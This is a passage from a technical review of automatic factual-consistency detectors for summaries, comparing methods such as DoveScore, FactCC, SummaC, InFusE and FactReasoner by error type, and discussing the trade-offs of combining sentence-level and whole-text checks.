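DoveScore's average AUC is 0.653, a large improvement on FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini given the whole text. On the hardest lies, DoveScore is slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini (0.579 against 0.586). The formula helps to explain this. If an output has eight events and two descriptions, all verified, exchanging two neighbouring events puts one of the 28 pairs in the wrong order and lowers the score from 1 to 0.97, even if the exchange shifts the blame from one person to another.

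The method also measures disorder with the same formula that Zheng and colleagues used to create the lies, so the benchmark suits it. It would miss a false causal link between two events in the right order, or a description attached to the wrong person.

### Detectors compared by type of error

MontageLie contains one deliberately planted kind of error. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) compares detectors on the errors that summarisers make by themselves. Three people labelled each sentence in 2,250 summaries. The researchers measured how closely each detector's scores correlated with the human judgements, then left out all errors of one type and measured again. If the correlation fell, the detector had been good at catching that type.

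FactCC was the best detector of errors within a single event, such as a wrong verb, participant or date. It was almost no help in detecting discourse errors, which are wrong pronouns and false links between statements, even though its training data included swapped pronouns. The arc model did best on discourse errors, although it checks the smallest units.

The arc model probably has this advantage, despite failing on copied sentences, because most summaries in FRANK use new wording, so a wrong pronoun or link often creates an arc that the source lacks. In a copied sentence, all the arcs are in the source. The advantage is modest, because the arc model's overall correlation with human judgements was only 0.16, and FactCC's was 0.20. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three other detectors on FRANK and found that they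 generally did worst on discourse errors.

Tang and colleagues left discourse errors out of their comparison because few of their datasets recorded them. They classified the remaining errors as intrinsic or extrinsic, and then by whether they were in a noun phrase or in the predicate (the verb and its modifiers). The table shows the share of faulty CNN/DailyMail summaries that each of three detectors caught.

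| Detector | Unit | Intrinsic, noun phrase | Intrinsic, predicate | Extrinsic, noun phrase | Extrinsic, predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | Whole summary | 56.3% | 45.0% | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| SummaC, simpler version | Sentence | 66.1% | 71.7% | 81.8% | 72.1% |
| Arc model trained on human labels | Arc | 59.6% | 53.3% | 67.7% | 62.8% |

In this test, the sentence-level detector caught more errors of every type. This included intrinsic errors, which often consist of a wrong relation between words from the source and so might seem best suited to arc-level checking. Added names and objects were easier for all three detectors to catch than misused ones.

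How the detectors rank depends on the data, however. On XSum, ChatGPT caught 74% to 86% of these four error types and SummaC caught 48% to 58%. Tang and colleagues excluded the arc model because it had trained on some of the XSum summaries. A detector can also catch many errors by flagging too much. ChatGPT's balanced accuracy on XSum was 60% to 69%, depending on the age of the summariser, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly half of the supported summaries. Most of the summaries in this test came from older summarisers, which made more obvious errors.

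Zhang and colleagues, who developed the sentence-level detector InFusE, scored single summary sentences against different premises. When the premise was the whole document, even supported sentences mostly scored near zero. Supported sentences scored much higher when the premise was a selection of source sentences, and InFusE separated them best from sentences with added information or false links. None of the methods worked well on wrong pronouns, although the test included few of these errors.

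Pronouns in the source can also cause difficulty. Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, trained a detector on semantic frames, each of which combines a verb with all its participants and circumstances. In one article, the police commissioner for Sussex wants to look at taking over two fire services, but the summary calls her the commissioner for West Sussex. To see the mistake, a reader has to connect the commissioner's name and title in one sentence with "she" in another. The detector reported no error, and the frames it highlighted referred to her only as "she" or "her".

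Frames improved accuracy very little overall. Chan and colleagues' detector predicted the type of error with a balanced accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 63.6% for a BERT model without frames. Both did worse on summaries from newer models than on those from the oldest.

Language models that read the whole text often miss a different kind of error, true information that the source does not contain. Among the errors that Peisakhovsky and colleagues' four models missed, this kind was the most common. For example, an article reported that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid, and the summary added the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. When annotators replaced such missed details with false ones of the same kind, the models detected 88.1% of the false versions. The models apparently accept information they learned in training, whether or not it is in the source. Checking smaller units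 might not prevent this, because the same model would still judge each claim.

### Checking at more than one level

If each level misses different errors, a detector could use several levels. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested one arrangement, in which a verdict on the whole summary determines whether a language model looks for individual errors. The table gives the F1 for finding errors, averaged across their four models.

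| Procedure | F1 |
|---|---|
| List the errors directly, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.60 |
| Split the summary into atomic claims and check each one | 0.55 |
| Ask the same model for a verdict on the whole summary, then list errors | 0.54 |
| Get the whole-summary verdict from TrueTeacher, then list errors | 0.60 |
| Start from the correct whole-summary label, then list errors | 0.63 |

Adding a whole-summary verdict helped only when that verdict was always right, and then by just three points. When asked for a single verdict, the models passed too many summaries that contained errors. Verdicts were better when the models first listed all the errors and a program then rejected any summary with at least one.

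In this arrangement, the whole-summary verdict can remove warnings but not add them. To catch wrong combinations, a detector must reject an output if either the units or the whole text fails. DoveScore and ExtEval do something similar for particular problems by adding a check on order or on references.

A joint model of all the claims can still miss errors in how they are arranged. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) calculates the probability of each claim in an output from a network of entailments and contradictions. In one example, one retrieved passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. A third passage contradicts the second, and the probability rises to 0.59. The network links passages to claims and to other passages, but it does not link claims to each other. Rearranging the claims, as in MontageLie, would therefore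 leave their probabilities unchanged.

Rejecting an output when either check fails also raises the rate of false alarms. If the unit check and the whole-text check each wrongly flag 10% of supported outputs, and their mistakes are independent, the combined detector wrongly flags 19%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common the errors are that only the whole-text check can find. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain such an error, roughly the rate of broken entailment in the copied summaries, and the other 950 are sound. If the whole-text check catches 60% of these errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs, it produces 30 correct warnings and 95 false ones.
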